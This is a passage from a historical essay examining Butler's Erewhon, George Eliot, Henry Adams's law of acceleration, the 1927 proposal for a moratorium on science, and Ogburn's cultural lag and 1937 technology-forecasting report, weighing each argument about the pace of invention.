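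Much depends on whether machines will always need people. A spade does nothing until somebody picks it up, but a steam engine with a governor adjusts its own speed, which the treatise takes as a beginning of independent life. A defender of the reply could say that the heart also beats without instructions and is still part of the body. But a heart can't outlive the body, whereas the treatise expects machines eventually to feed themselves and reproduce without help. The reply describes the engines of 1872 better than the treatise does, but it gives no reason to think that later machines, which are the ones the treatise warns about, won't become independent.

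The reply also doesn't make dependence less of a problem. If machines are limbs, they are even harder to give up than tools. That would be a good objection to destroying them, but also a reason to think carefully before building more.

The Erewhonians found the treatise more convincing than its opponent's argument. But they kept one of the opponent's ideas and still measure a rich man's importance in horsepower, rating the traveller's host, an embezzler, at 500,000 or more.

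### What Butler told Darwin

Some reviewers of the first edition thought Butler was making fun of Darwin's theory in the chapters on machines. Butler assured Darwin in a letter that he was not (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project). He called the idea that machines would supplant people an "obviously absurd theory". He had first worked it out for amusement, and had put it in the novel to show "how easy it is to be plausible" with a little ingenuity and distortion.

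Samuel Butler said his real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, a bishop who had defended Christianity by arguing from the known course of nature to things nobody can observe. The bishop pointed out that living creatures pass through enormous changes, as when a grub becomes a fly, and concluded that people should not assume death destroys them. The treatise in *Erewhon* begins with a similar argument, that consciousness once appeared where no observer would have expected it and so might appear again in machines.

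Butler told Darwin that he had hidden this target because the book already contained as much heresy as it could bear, an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and the chapters were funnier without one. In the preface to the second edition, he again denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", but he still wouldn't name the book he had in mind.

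This letter should be read with some caution, because Butler admired Darwin and had good reason to reassure him. But he told a similar story in *Unconscious Memory* (1880), after he had turned against Darwin and no longer had that reason. He recalled that he had soon given up the idea of living machines for the idea of machines as limbs, which he believed more, though there was "more amusement in the other view". He said he still thought limbs the best way of looking at machines in 1870 and 1871, while he was writing *Erewhon*. If he remembered correctly, he gave his own opinion to the writer who loses the argument.

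This later account is biased, because Butler wanted his early ideas to look like steps towards his theory of inherited memory. It also makes the Cellarius letter sound less like a pure joke. Butler says he began with the hypothesis that living things might be very complicated machines, and asked why machines should not then become complicated enough to count as alive. By 1880 he had come to think the line between living and lifeless matter was arbitrary, which is close to the treatise's starting point, but he did not accept its call to destroy the engines.

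### What readers have made of it

Readers have disagreed ever since. Literariness' *Analysis of Samuel Butler's Erewhon* (2025) reports that many early readers thought the novel anti-Darwinian, while later critics thought Butler had predicted accurately and believed in the proper use of technology. Kerrigan surveys several more readings. Hans-Peter Breuer and Daniel Howard, who edited the novel in 1981, thought that applying evolution to machines at least seemed to show that Darwin's theory was more a metaphor than an explanation. Herbert Sussman considered the 1863 letter propaganda against machines. Basil Willey thought Butler was just seeing how high he could build a "card-castle of ideas" before it fell down.

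Kerrigan thinks Butler wrote the letter as a light-hearted thought experiment, to see how far the idea would go, and turned it into satire only later, for the novel. This fits what Butler said in 1872 and 1880. Sussman's reading has less support because, as Kerrigan points out, nothing else Butler wrote suggests that he was hostile to machinery. *Babbage Meets Darwin* assumes that the treatise represents Butler's own thinking because it grew out of his earlier articles. But those articles took both sides, and Butler said he preferred the side opposed to the treatise.

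Some recent readers have also taken the letter at face value. In January 2025 Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shared it on social media, commenting that the question of pausing or stopping AI was more than 161 years old. TechSpot then reported on Butler's "prescient warnings". The question is that old whether or not Butler was joking, but the letter is poor evidence that he feared machines.

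### Judging the argument without its author

An argument is good if its premises are true and support its conclusion, whether or not the person making it is serious. Atmore works from this view, examining the treatise step by step in a way that hardly depends on how serious Butler was.

Whether Butler meant what he wrote matters more if someone uses him as a witness. It would be important to know if he were an engineer reporting that the machines in his workshop were getting out of hand. But the treatise offers no private knowledge of this kind, and its facts about steam engines, population and competition were available to anyone in 1872.

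Butler's wish to make an absurd conclusion plausible is still a reason to read the argument more carefully, since he was free to choose examples that helped it and leave out those that didn't. The novel contains hints of this. The treatise's author is a professor of hypothetics, the study of imaginary cases, and the traveller says that the professors he meets often defend what they know to be untrue.

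Analogy deserves the most suspicion, because Butler used the same comparison between machines and bodies to reach two incompatible conclusions, that machines are rival creatures and that they are parts of us. Atmore gives a similar example from outside the novel. William Paley compared living things to machines and thought he was learning about the mind of God, but Darwin showed that Paley had been describing how matter organises itself.

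An Erewhonian scholar sees a little knob under the bowl of the traveller's tobacco pipe and decides that it is "rudimentary", like an organ that an animal no longer uses. He thinks it must once have been a broad base that kept the hot bowl from marking the table. Back in England, the traveller looks this up and finds that the scholar was right. Pipe-makers copy older pipes with small changes, much as offspring differ slightly from their parents. The analogy therefore helps explain why a useless part can be a clue to the past in both cases, but it doesn't show that pipes are alive or want anything.

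The treatise's claim that machines will become conscious rivals depends heavily on analogy. Its claim that machines were improving faster than human bodies depends on analogy much less, because people could see new machines arriving but saw no comparable change in their children's bodies. Its account of dependence requires no analogy, since a population that grows by using steam will suffer if it suddenly loses steam, even if the engine is lifeless. Butler's irony is therefore a good reason to doubt that machines will become conscious rivals, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they were improving quickly or that people depended on them.

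### George Eliot's unconscious machines

Seven years after *Erewhon*, the novelist George Eliot described a similar future in *Shadows Of The Coming Race* (1879), a short chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. The chapter is a conversation. Its narrator, who has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and sorts the good from the bad, wonders whether "steely organisms" will one day replace people. His cheerful friend Trost replies that machines are only extensions of the human body: "When we cease, they cease."

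This repeats the machinate-mammal reply, and the narrator attacks its weak point. Trost has often told him that machines will need less and less attention as they improve, so he asks why they should not learn to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. Natural selection would then drive people out. By that time most people would be weak and dull from having too little to do, and the cleverest would have worn themselves out trying to follow the machines' discoveries.

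Eliot's version avoids a difficulty in Butler's, whose treatise spends many pages trying to show that machines might become conscious. Eliot's machines replace people without ever becoming conscious, and hold "mute discussions" on a planet where nobody is left. Eliot's narrator expects progress to continue because each new invention shows the way to further discoveries, whereas the treatise relied on competition and on people's belief that better machines serve their interests. He looks ahead "a thousand years or so", compared with the treatise's hundred thousand, but doesn't explain the figure.

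Butler believed that Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* suggests she could have reached the same ideas independently, since she had read the *Origin* within days of its publication and her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing about whether animals are machines. Her title refers to a different novel, Edward Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race* (1871).

Nobody in her chapter proposes to stop or even watch the machines. The closest the narrator comes is a passing wish for "an occasional famine of invention", so that people unfit for higher work will still have something to do. When Trost angrily asks whose premises these are, the narrator answers, "Nobody really holds them." He compares them to walking on one's head for a show, and real belief to running away from an explosion.

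## Henry Adams measures acceleration

Henry Adams, an American historian and the grandson and great-grandson of presidents, spent the Civil War in London as secretary to his father, the United States minister. On 11 April 1862, fourteen months before Butler's letter to the *Press*, he wrote to his brother Charles, a Union officer, about warships. American Heritage's *Henry Adams' Prophecy* (2024) links the letter to the Confederate ironclad *Merrimac*'s attack on wooden ships at Hampton Roads, Virginia, a month earlier.

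Adams found the British bewildered. In the letter, printed in *A Cycle of Adams Letters*, he wrote that they had discovered two weeks earlier that their wooden navy was useless. The day before he wrote, they had admitted that the *Warrior* and their other new iron ships were no better, and their expensive Armstrong guns had also failed. By his count, two navies and a system of artillery had become obsolete within three weeks.

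Adams then told his brother Charles that "Man has mounted science, and is now run away with". He predicted that before many more centuries man would invent engines "beyond his strength to control", and that the human race might commit suicide "by blowing up the world". He also expected people to cruise in space and perhaps to tilt the earth so that every zone got its share of warmth. He conceded that Charles might think it all nonsense.

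Adams was twenty-four and in high spirits, but this is close to an argument from the pace of change. He was alarmed at how quickly the ships went out of date, and he feared what would replace them. His evidence was thin, since the three weeks measured only how long a government took to lose confidence in ships that had taken years to build. He asked for neither monitoring nor restraint, and he thought the change would give the United States almost unlimited prospects.

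### Coal as a measure of speed

Some forty years after Butler's letter, Adams tried to measure the speed that Butler had written about but never measured. He did so in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*. He chose coal as his measure because people in the nineteenth century already judged progress by how much of it they mined, and because it drove the steam engines. He also allowed for better engines, which got three or four times as much power from a ton in 1900 as in 1840. Counting both the coal and the better engines, he claimed that the power people obtained from coal had doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900. With that doubling time, power would have doubled six times in the sixty years, a sixty-four-fold increase.

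Adams's example was the ocean steamer. In 1905 anyone could use 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean for a small sum. Adams halved this figure for every ten years he went back, which gives 15,000 in 1895 and about 234 in 1835. He called the result accurate enough for his purposes.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Adams started from one modern ship and assumed the rate, so he calculated all the figures for earlier years rather than observing them. Real ships could differ greatly from his figures. The *Great Eastern*, Butler's example of advanced machinery, went into service at the end of the 1850s with engines of roughly 8,000 horsepower, while Adams's method gives a little over 1,000 for that time.

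The coal figures hold up better. A table in the Encyclopédie de l'énergie, an online reference work, puts world coal use at the equivalent of 28 million tonnes of oil in 1840 and 207 million in 1880, so it doubled about every fourteen years. Coal use in 1900 can be roughly estimated. Our World in Data attributes about half of the world's energy that year to coal and the other half to biomass, such as wood and crop waste. Biomass supplied 476 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 1870 and was growing slowly, so coal must have reached about 500 million by 1900.

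That is an eighteenfold increase in sixty years. Power that doubles every ten years grows sixty-four times in that period, and if engines improved as much as Adams thought, this required coal use to grow between sixteen and twenty-one times. His ten-year doubling is therefore about right for the period he measured, provided his figure for the engines is correct.

Adams could find no rate for the intensity of heat that industry used, or for newly discovered forces such as radiation, so he applied the ten-year doubling period to them and called it "carefully conservative". He had no statistics for the years before 1820, but suggested that power might have doubled every twenty-five or fifty years in the eighteenth century. He added that the doubling period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted".

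A quantity that doubles every ten years grows by larger and larger amounts, but its percentage growth rate stays the same. To show that progress was speeding up in the stronger sense of a rising percentage growth rate, Adams needed to show that doubling had taken longer in an earlier period. The Encyclopédie's figures offer some support, since coal use took about twenty years to double between 1800 and 1840, compared with about fourteen afterwards.

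### What happened after 1900

Adams knew that many readers would expect growth to slow down, and he replied that people had been expecting this for fifty years. John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and economist, had written in 1848 of a "stationary state" in which wealth and population would stop growing. According to Adams, two generations expected this state to follow the explosion of new power, and men who were elderly in the 1840s died believing in it. Meanwhile coal output kept doubling, and then the discovery of radium suggested that matter held far more energy than anyone had supposed.

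Adams simplified Mill, who looked forward to the stationary state and thought invention could continue in it. But Adams was right that people who expected a slowdown had wrongly thought they knew when it would come. Their error was a good reason not to count on a slowdown, but it wasn't evidence that growth would continue. Growth in coal did not continue at anything like the old rate.

At Adams's rate of one doubling every ten years, coal use would have doubled twelve and a half times between 1900 and 2025, growing by a factor of about 5,800. Coal use reached a record 166 exajoules in 2025, Carbon Brief reports in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*. That is equivalent to about 4,000 million tonnes of oil, or eight times the estimate for 1900. Coal use therefore doubled about every forty years, and at Adams's rate the world would now be using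 some seven hundred times as much coal as it does. The International Energy Agency's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) puts growth in coal demand in 2025 at 0.3 per cent, a rate at which demand would take more than two centuries to double.

Coal alone is a harsh test, because oil, gas and other sources later replaced it for much of its work, and because Adams was interested in useful power. A more generous test compares everything the world's energy industries supplied in 2025, which Carbon Brief puts at more than 600 exajoules, with coal alone in 1900. The increase is about thirtyfold. If machines also now get ten times as much useful work from the same energy, the increase is about three hundredfold, still only a twentieth of what doubling every ten years requires.

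The slowdown in coal doesn't show that machines in general improved more slowly after 1900. Coal measured how much power people had for moving and heating things, so it would not reflect a machine that did something entirely new with very little energy. It was a good measure for the age of steam, but Adams treated the trend as a law for all of history.

### Phases that become shorter and shorter

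Adams came to believe that a new age had begun with electricity. Hatch, in *History, Science, and Metaphor*, traces this belief to the Paris Exposition of 1900, where Adams sat for hours in front of the great dynamos, which generated electric current. That November he wrote to his friend John Hay, the secretary of state, that the period from 1900 to 1930 was in full swing and would break its neck long before it was over "if it tries to keep up the speed".

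He worked this into a theory in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which he finished on 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it after Henry's death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams took the idea of a phase from Willard Gibbs, a mathematical physicist at Yale. Ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and it changes phase at a critical point that depends on temperature and pressure. Adams supposed that human thought was also a substance with phases. He replaced pressure with the attraction of nature's forces on the mind, and temperature with acceleration.

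Adams first tried to model the movement of thought on the path of a comet falling towards the sun, but decided that a comet was too slow. He wrote that, by any measure known to science, society's power and movement had grown a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, between 1800 and 1900. He therefore turned to electricity and to what he called the law of squares, by which thought in each phase moves at the square of its average speed in the phase before. He also assumed that each phase lasts the square root of the previous phase's length.

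The Mechanical Phase began in about 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and lasted 300 years. The Religious Phase before it must then have lasted 300 × 300, or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase after it would last the square root of 300, or a little over 17 years, and end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase, named after the ether that physicists then believed filled space, would last about four years and bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams added that if the Mechanical Phase went on for another hundred years, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

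Adams also mentioned that a physicist might date the end of the Mechanical Phase to about 1870, when the dynamo came into use, but he didn't work out what would follow from that date. The first row of this table shows the result.

| End of the Mechanical Phase | End of the Electric Phase | End of the Ethereal Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 1886 | 1890 |
| 1900 | 1917 | 1921 |
| 2000 | 2020 | about 2025 |

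On the earliest date, thought had reached its limit almost twenty years before Adams wrote the essay.

A worse fault is that the rule gives different results in different units of time, which no law of nature can do. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is sixty, so someone who counts in months finds that the Electric Phase lasts five years and ends in 1905. Someone who counts in centuries takes the square root of three and gets about 173 years, which puts the end in 2073.

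The rule also doesn't lead to a final date. A two-year phase would follow a four-year one, then one of about seventeen months, and so on, with each phase shorter than the last but none shorter than a year. Adams put the limit of thought at 1921 only because he decided that the Ethereal Phase was the last. He also gave no sign by which people would recognise the limit, so it is unclear how anyone could have checked the prediction.

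Adams was vague about what would happen next. Thought might come to rest, in an "indefinitely long stationary period" like the one Mill had foreseen. Or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change of water into vapour. He said he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and left physicists to supply the real values.

Although its arithmetic fails, the essay raises a possibility that is absent from the coal figures, that people will have less and less time to adjust to each change. If power doubles every ten years, they always have ten years to adjust to the next doubling. But if each period of change is much shorter than the one before, institutions that coped with all the earlier changes may be too slow for the next. That would be a strong reason to act early, but it needs better evidence than Adams's square-root calculation.

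### Borrowed physics

Historians have harshly criticised Adams's science. *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* (Burich, 1987) summarises the standard criticism, made by William Jordy in 1952. Jordy accused Adams of distorting, oversimplifying and sometimes misunderstanding physics because he was obsessed with finding one simple scheme for all of history. Jordy's main target was a later work, *A Letter to American Teachers of History* (1910), in which Adams used the second law of thermodynamics, according to which energy gradually becomes unavailable for useful work, to argue that civilisation was running down.

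Burich thinks Adams used the second law of thermodynamics as a deliberate paradox, to provoke historians into defending free will, and that Jordy and most later historians failed to see this. He shows that Adams owned and annotated serious books on physics, and had marked a passage explaining that the second law rests on probability. Adams therefore had reason to know that the law gave poor support to a theory in which everything is predetermined. He called his science a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "joke", and said that his colleagues would prove him wrong if they reacted to him at all.

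This is plausible for the *Letter*, which most of Burich's evidence concerns, but less certain for the essay on phases. Brooks Adams admitted that his brother loved paradox but insisted that he was "intensely serious" about his philosophy. Henry Adams's intentions, like Butler's, are hard to establish, but they don't affect the coal figures or the square roots.

Hatch's article makes a comparison that damages Adams's physics more than the question of his sincerity does. In June 1900 the inventor Nikola Tesla published an essay that also treated humanity as a moving mass subject to the laws of mechanics. Tesla wanted the mass to go faster, and recommended food, peace and work as the means. Adams borrowed much the same physics that year but expected the acceleration to end in disaster, so the physics evidently didn't determine either man's conclusion. James (1987) suggests that Adams's gloom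 came from a religious cast of mind, which longed for something absolute and found chaos.

### Why Adams proposed nothing

In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams writes that railway accidents came close to the carnage of war, that cars and firearms "ravaged society", and that the bombs anarchists threw would double in force and number every ten years at the existing rate of progress. He considered it far more serious that the number of trained minds pursuing new forces had grown from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. If he was right, the growth would be hard to stop, because every new force attracted more people to look for the next.

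Adams also compared the growth of power with people's ability to understand it, whereas Butler's treatise had compared machines with the human body, which hardly changes. Adams thought that the average mind had already given up by 1850 and could no longer even understand the problem in 1900. He wrote that society had so far always managed to react to new forces, and that nothing proved it would now fail. But if the acceleration continued for another generation, he thought it would "require a new social mind", and to get there the mind "would need to jump". He had a rough figure for the growth of power, but none for how quickly people learn or institutions adapt.

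Adams thought it foolish to call for a slower pace. A law of acceleration would not relax "to suit the convenience of man", he wrote, and resistance to a superior mass was "futile and fatal". Whether a teacher in 1900 encouraged the new forces, resisted them or tried to strike a balance, the forces would go on educating people. The most a teacher could hope for was to teach the mind to react. Adams had no scheme to suggest to the "new American", who he thought would know how to control unlimited power by the year 2000. Further study had little appeal for him either. Another ten years would show whether the law held, but he was in his sixties and did not much want to wait.

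Adams's case against restraint depends on his law of acceleration being right. But the growth of coal output was never fixed in the way a comet's motion is. It depended on what mine owners, manufacturers and governments decided, and it slowed greatly after 1900. The slowdown doesn't prove that anyone could have caused it on purpose, but Adams could not infer from the rate of growth alone that resistance was futile.

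Adams could have made a better case from what he saw in 1862. The British could not have kept their wooden navy by deciding that warships were changing too fast, because the French and the Americans would have gone on building ironclads. Restraint by one country might have been both futile and fatal, and this argument doesn't depend on his comet analogy. It leaves open whether the naval powers could have agreed to stop together, which his law of acceleration rules out from the start.

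## A holiday from science and a watch on inventions, 1927 to 1937

Henry Adams thought it futile to ask for a slower pace of invention, but E. A. Burroughs, the Bishop of Ripon, asked for one on 4 September 1927. Preaching in Leeds to members of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which was holding its annual meeting there, he suggested that physicists and chemists might take ten years off.

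The American sociologist William Ogburn was already studying the same complaint, that inventions change life faster than people adjust. He wanted governments to track new inventions so that laws and institutions could be ready sooner, but he did not want to stop the inventors.

### The sermon in Leeds

*Bishop's Hint to Scientists* (1927), in the Auckland *Sun*, is one of the fuller press reports of the sermon. Burroughs asked whether people had lost their sense of direction among so many discoveries. He thought people could get on "very happily" if aviation, wireless and television advanced no further. "At the risk of being lynched by some of my hearers", he suggested that people outside science might be no less happy if every physics and chemistry laboratory closed for ten years and the scientists put their energy into "recovering the lost art of getting on together".

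Collins's *British Association for the Advancement of Science and Public Attitudes to Science* (1978) explains that Burroughs thought science was too successful, not that it was brutish or irrelevant. He believed it was changing society faster than people could change themselves, and he doubted that they should go on adding to their physical powers without "parallel progress" morally and spiritually. The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927) summarised his argument as the claim that human nature could not yet safely use the powers science gave it each year.

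This is an argument from pace, but Butler and Adams had compared technical progress with people's bodies and minds, while Burroughs compared it with their morals. He had no measure of either progress or morals, so nobody could have told after ten years whether people had caught up and the laboratories could reopen. He also spoke of "a ruin already visible", which is closer to an argument from present harm. His listeners could think of their own examples, since a war fought with aircraft and poison gas had ended less than nine years earlier.

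He proposed a moratorium for a stated period. This was much milder than Butler's remedy, since it would have left all existing aeroplanes and wireless sets in use.

Burroughs probably did not expect anyone to carry out the ten-year closure. The remark about lynching was a joke, and Collins reports that *The Times* thought he "can hardly have been serious". Burroughs wrote to the American physicist Robert Millikan in March 1930, protesting that he had spoken "with a broad smile". But he did not take back his reason for the proposal. *The Spectator* quotes what he told the *Evening Standard* after the sermon: "We cannot get on without a change of mind in man." He seems to have meant this diagnosis seriously and proposed the closure to make people listen to it.

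### How scientists answered

A few days before the sermon, Sir Arthur Keith, the Association's president, had defended Darwin's account of human descent in his address. Several newspapers therefore treated the sermon as the Church's answer to Darwin. Keith did too, calling it a "bitter attack" on his address, according to *No Rest* (Sun, Auckland, 1927). The Spectator pointed out that the sermon did not mention Darwinism.

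Keith responded to the idea of a holiday by saying that scientists "cannot rest. Nothing can rest." He was treating a choice as a law of nature, as Adams did with his law of acceleration. The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge, a former president of the Association, said that the bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who had been alarmed by trains going forty miles an hour (TIME's *At Leeds*). Lodge was right that many people had worried about new machines for no good reason, but the bishop was worried about the pace of invention, not the speed of a particular machine.

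Millikan (1930) took the proposal more seriously. He argued that if people let fear deter them from searching for truth, they might as well give up trying to live intelligently and go back to savagery. He thought that humanity's long rise from superstition and ignorance showed the value of research. This is good evidence that research has done more good than harm over the centuries, but little evidence about the effects of the ten-year pause in two sciences that Burroughs proposed, which would have left existing knowledge in place.

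Collins finds that scientists stayed extremely sensitive to the idea of a moratorium until the Second World War. After 1927 the Association's presidents were almost obliged to spend part of their address on the benefits of science. Collins quotes the historian Carroll Pursell, who thought the scientists either greatly overestimated support for a moratorium or saw an advantage in "beating a dead horse".

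Some of them accepted the diagnosis. Jan Smuts, the former South African prime minister who was president in 1931, agreed that the gap between scientific and ethical progress was dangerous and thought that science should help to close it, but he did not explain how. That month's editorial in Nature (1931), "Science and Humanity", was more definite. Collins reports that its writer, Rainald Brightman, wanted "not less research but more wisely and widely directed research", with more effort going into biology and the social sciences. Like Ogburn, he thought the slower side should speed up.

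### What the holiday would have cost

The possible harm to medicine is a better objection than Lodge's about the grandmother. Burroughs had anticipated it, since the Spectator notes that he exempted physiological research. But the exemption would not have protected medicine, because many medical advances begin in other sciences, as X-rays did in a physics laboratory.

If the laboratories had closed from September 1927 to September 1937, Prontosil, the first sulfa drug, would have arrived years later, and many patients would have died. The sulfa drugs were the first medicines to work well against a wide range of bacterial infections. Chemists at a German dye company made Prontosil in 1932, and by 1936 doctors in London were using it to save women with childbed fever.

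The same ten years included James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron, in 1932. Physicists used neutrons to split uranium at the end of 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945. With a ten-year holiday, both the bomb and British radar would probably have come too late for the Second World War. Engineers began to develop British radar in 1935, and it helped the Royal Air Force survive the summer of 1940. It is hard to say whether the world would have been better off. Nobody could have weighed the benefits and harms in 1927, because nobody knew that the neutron, the sulfa drugs or radar were coming.

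Burroughs also gave no hint of how to close "every" laboratory. Much of the best physics of 1927 came from Göttingen and Copenhagen, and no international body could have shut laboratories there or checked that they stayed shut. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their study or manufacture. A treaty closing all physics and chemistry laboratories would have gone much further. If Britain alone had closed its laboratories, it would have fallen behind its rivals in military technology.

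### The holiday returns in the Depression

Kevles, in *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's*, reports that the proposal got more attention from the American press and pulpit in the early years of the Depression than it had in the 1920s. The English writer G. K. Chesterton argued for it, writing that there was nothing wrong with electricity except that modern man is not a god with thunderbolts but "a savage who is struck by lightning".

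By then many people complained that machines took jobs. The economic critic Stuart Chase told a New York women's club that sound films had put ten thousand cinema musicians out of work. This is an argument from present harm, like the knitters' complaint about wages. William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor, said that people who lost their jobs to machines in the 1920s could find work in new industries, but that there were now no new industries to take them. On this view, the harm a machine does depends partly on whether new jobs appear as quickly as old ones vanish.

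Meanwhile research did slow down for lack of money. Kevles writes that Congress cut the budgets of the federal scientific agencies by an average of 12.5 per cent, and gave the Bureau of Standards almost 26 per cent less than in 1931. Washington University in St Louis could not afford to equip its new physics building and turned the third floor into a children's skating rink.

The cuts show that Keith was at least partly wrong to say that science could not rest, because a legislature could slow some of it within a year or two. But the cuts were made without regard to which research was dangerous. Burroughs had also wanted to move the money and the physicists to the study of getting on together, which was harder than stopping research, and nobody did it.

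People still remembered the idea after the war, but not always who had proposed it. In *Values in Education*, a letter to the Spectator in April 1946, Mozley (1946) corrected an article that had credited the ten-year holiday to the Bishop of Bradford.

### Cultural lag

Ogburn, who later taught at the University of Chicago, introduced the idea of cultural lag in a 1922 book on social change. He used "culture" to mean everything people make and pass on. Its material part includes tools, machines and buildings. Another part, which he called the adaptive culture, consists of the laws, customs and habits by which people adjust to those things. A cultural lag occurs when two connected parts of culture fit each other and one then changes earlier or more than the other, so they fit less well until the other catches up.

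His best-known example is compensation for industrial accidents. Before factories spread in the United States, most people worked with simple tools in small workshops, and the law of negligence, which let an injured worker sue whoever had been careless, served them tolerably well. After the Civil War, fast and heavy machinery made work far more dangerous. The textbook chapter *Sources of Social Change* explains that injured workers still had to sue the person at fault, often a fellow worker with no money, and so could not get adequate compensation. American states did not begin to pass lasting laws making employers pay for accidents, whoever had been careless, until around 1910. Ogburn counted the years from about 1870 until these laws as the lag, roughly forty years in which workers or their families bore most of the cost.

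The example shows three things that someone must establish before calling a delay a cultural lag. The law and the work must have fitted each other reasonably well at the start. Dates must show that the work changed before the law did. And the fit must have worsened between those two changes, as the uncompensated injuries show it did here.

Ogburn thought that material culture usually leads because inventions accumulate. Later inventors can combine each new device with others, so the more devices there are, the faster new ones appear. Laws and customs face more obstacles to change. Floyd Allport's review *Social Change* (1924) lists some that Ogburn described, including vested interests, tradition, habit and social pressure. Ogburn also listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus and the telephone. If inventions are so likely once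 the groundwork exists, closing one laboratory delays an invention only until another laboratory makes it.

Cultural lag adds an estimate of how long an institution takes to respond, which Adams's account lacked. It also shows why the pace of invention would matter even if each invention were manageable. A society that takes forty years to adjust to a major invention has one adjustment under way at a time if such inventions arrive every forty years, but four if they arrive every ten. The lag is the same in both cases, but people live with four times as much disorder. The real world is less tidy, since inventions differ in size and some adjustments help with others.

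Critics attacked the idea soon and often. Allport found Ogburn's treatment of lag brilliant and convincing, but objected that he treated culture as something separate from what people do. The accident laws show why this matters. Calling their delay a lag obscures the conflict of interests behind it. Many employers preferred the old law because it saved them money, and courts struck down some of the early attempts to replace it.

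Deciding that a law has fallen behind also involves a value judgment. Somebody who thought that workers should bear the risks of their trade would have seen no lag in 1900. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the long popularity of the idea of lag, argues that the concept let social scientists appear impartial while they took sides. The concept can still be useful, but anyone who uses it should state what counts as a good fit, as Ogburn could easily have done for injured workers.

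### The report of 1937

Ogburn soon had a chance to put the idea into practice. Kim and Solovey (2022), in *'The Machine Takes Our Jobs Away'*, show that he saw unemployment caused by machines as closely connected with cultural lag, and by the mid-1930s many American officials were worried about such unemployment. He directed *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), a report for the National Resources Committee, the federal government's planning body. A subcommittee of its science committee prepared the report, with specialists writing on farming, mining, transport, communications, power and other fields. According to TIME's *Whither Technology?*, the report ran to 450,000 words, and President Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise down the Potomac.

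The subcommittee concluded that inventions were still increasing and that nobody should expect the social changes they cause to stop. It also concluded that governments could foresee those changes, because an invention takes time to progress from obscure experiments, improve, spread and finally alter how people live. The subcommittee estimated that, on average, about thirty years pass between an invention's origins and its social effects.

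S. C. Gilfillan, who wrote the chapter on predicting inventions, gave a more detailed estimate based on nineteen inventions that people had voted the most useful of those introduced between 1888 and 1913. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use, another 14 before commercial success, and 12 more before important use. The total is 50 years, or 38 if the count stops at commercial success. Because the average depends a good deal on the start and end points chosen, thirty years is best taken as a rough figure.

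All nineteen inventions were also successes from an earlier period, when far fewer people worked in laboratories. If invention was speeding up, as the subcommittee believed, the time from laboratory to wide use might be getting shorter too. The past average would then overstate how much warning people could expect.

The subcommittee picked thirteen inventions to study further, all of which might soon come into wide use. It also recommended that several federal departments and agencies form a joint committee to keep following technical developments and identify the occupations and industries they were likely to affect. Science committees inside the departments would report regularly on new inventions and their social effects, and a permanent national board would coordinate planning. The subcommittee did not propose slowing any invention. It was more concerned that business interests were holding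 some back, and it wanted a review of the patent laws.

### How the forecasts turned out

The thirteen inventions have had mixed careers in the United States.

| Invention | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton picker | Machines harvested about half the crop by 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970 |
| Air conditioning | Spread to ordinary homes from the 1950s, and now cools nearly nine in ten |
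| Plastics | In use almost everywhere after the Second World War |
| Photoelectric cell | Common in automatic doors, alarms and light meters |
| Artificial fibres from cellulose | Rayon grew, but nylon and polyester, which do not come from cellulose, overtook it |
| Synthetic rubber | More than 700,000 tons a year by 1944, after Japan cut off natural rubber |
| Prefabricated houses | Remained a minority of new houses |
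| Television | In 9 per cent of homes in 1950 and almost 90 per cent in 1960 |
| Facsimile transmission | Offices adopted the fax machine widely only in the 1980s |
| Automobile trailer | Developed into the mobile home, a common form of cheap housing |
| Petrol from coal | Important in wartime Germany and later in South Africa, but not in the United States |
| Steep-flight aircraft | Helicopters found special uses but never became everyday transport |
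| Tray agriculture (crops grown in nutrient solution) | A small part of farming, mostly in greenhouses |

About half of the inventions on the list became part of ordinary life within twenty-five years. That is a respectable result, but the list was not very daring, because working versions of most of the inventions already existed in 1937 and some were on sale. The forecasters mainly had to judge which would spread.

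Television fits the thirty-year estimate well. According to TIME, members of the British Association went to see John Logie Baird's apparatus in Leeds in 1927, at the meeting where Burroughs wished television would advance no further. More than half of American homes had a set by 1954, twenty-seven years later.

The report contained no warning of nuclear weapons, antibiotics, jet aircraft or electronic computers. Work on some of these had already begun. Alexander Fleming had noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, and Frank Whittle tested a jet engine in England in April 1937, two months before the date on the report. A more thorough survey might have found both, although penicillin looked unpromising at the time. Nuclear weapons depended on a discovery made eighteen months after the report, so even a perfect survey of existing inventions would have missed them.

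The atomic bomb also took less than seven years from the splitting of uranium to Hiroshima, because a government at war spent about two billion dollars on it. An average of thirty years could be correct for most inventions and still be badly misleading about this one. Nuclear weapons are the invention for which a late response could have done the most damage. A watch on inventions can therefore get most of its forecasts right and still have a poor record once they are weighted by importance.

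In 1943 Congress stopped funding the planning body, by then called the National Resources Planning Board. Congress did not set up a permanent office to study new technology until 1972, when it founded the Office of Technology Assessment.

### Stopping the leader or speeding up the follower

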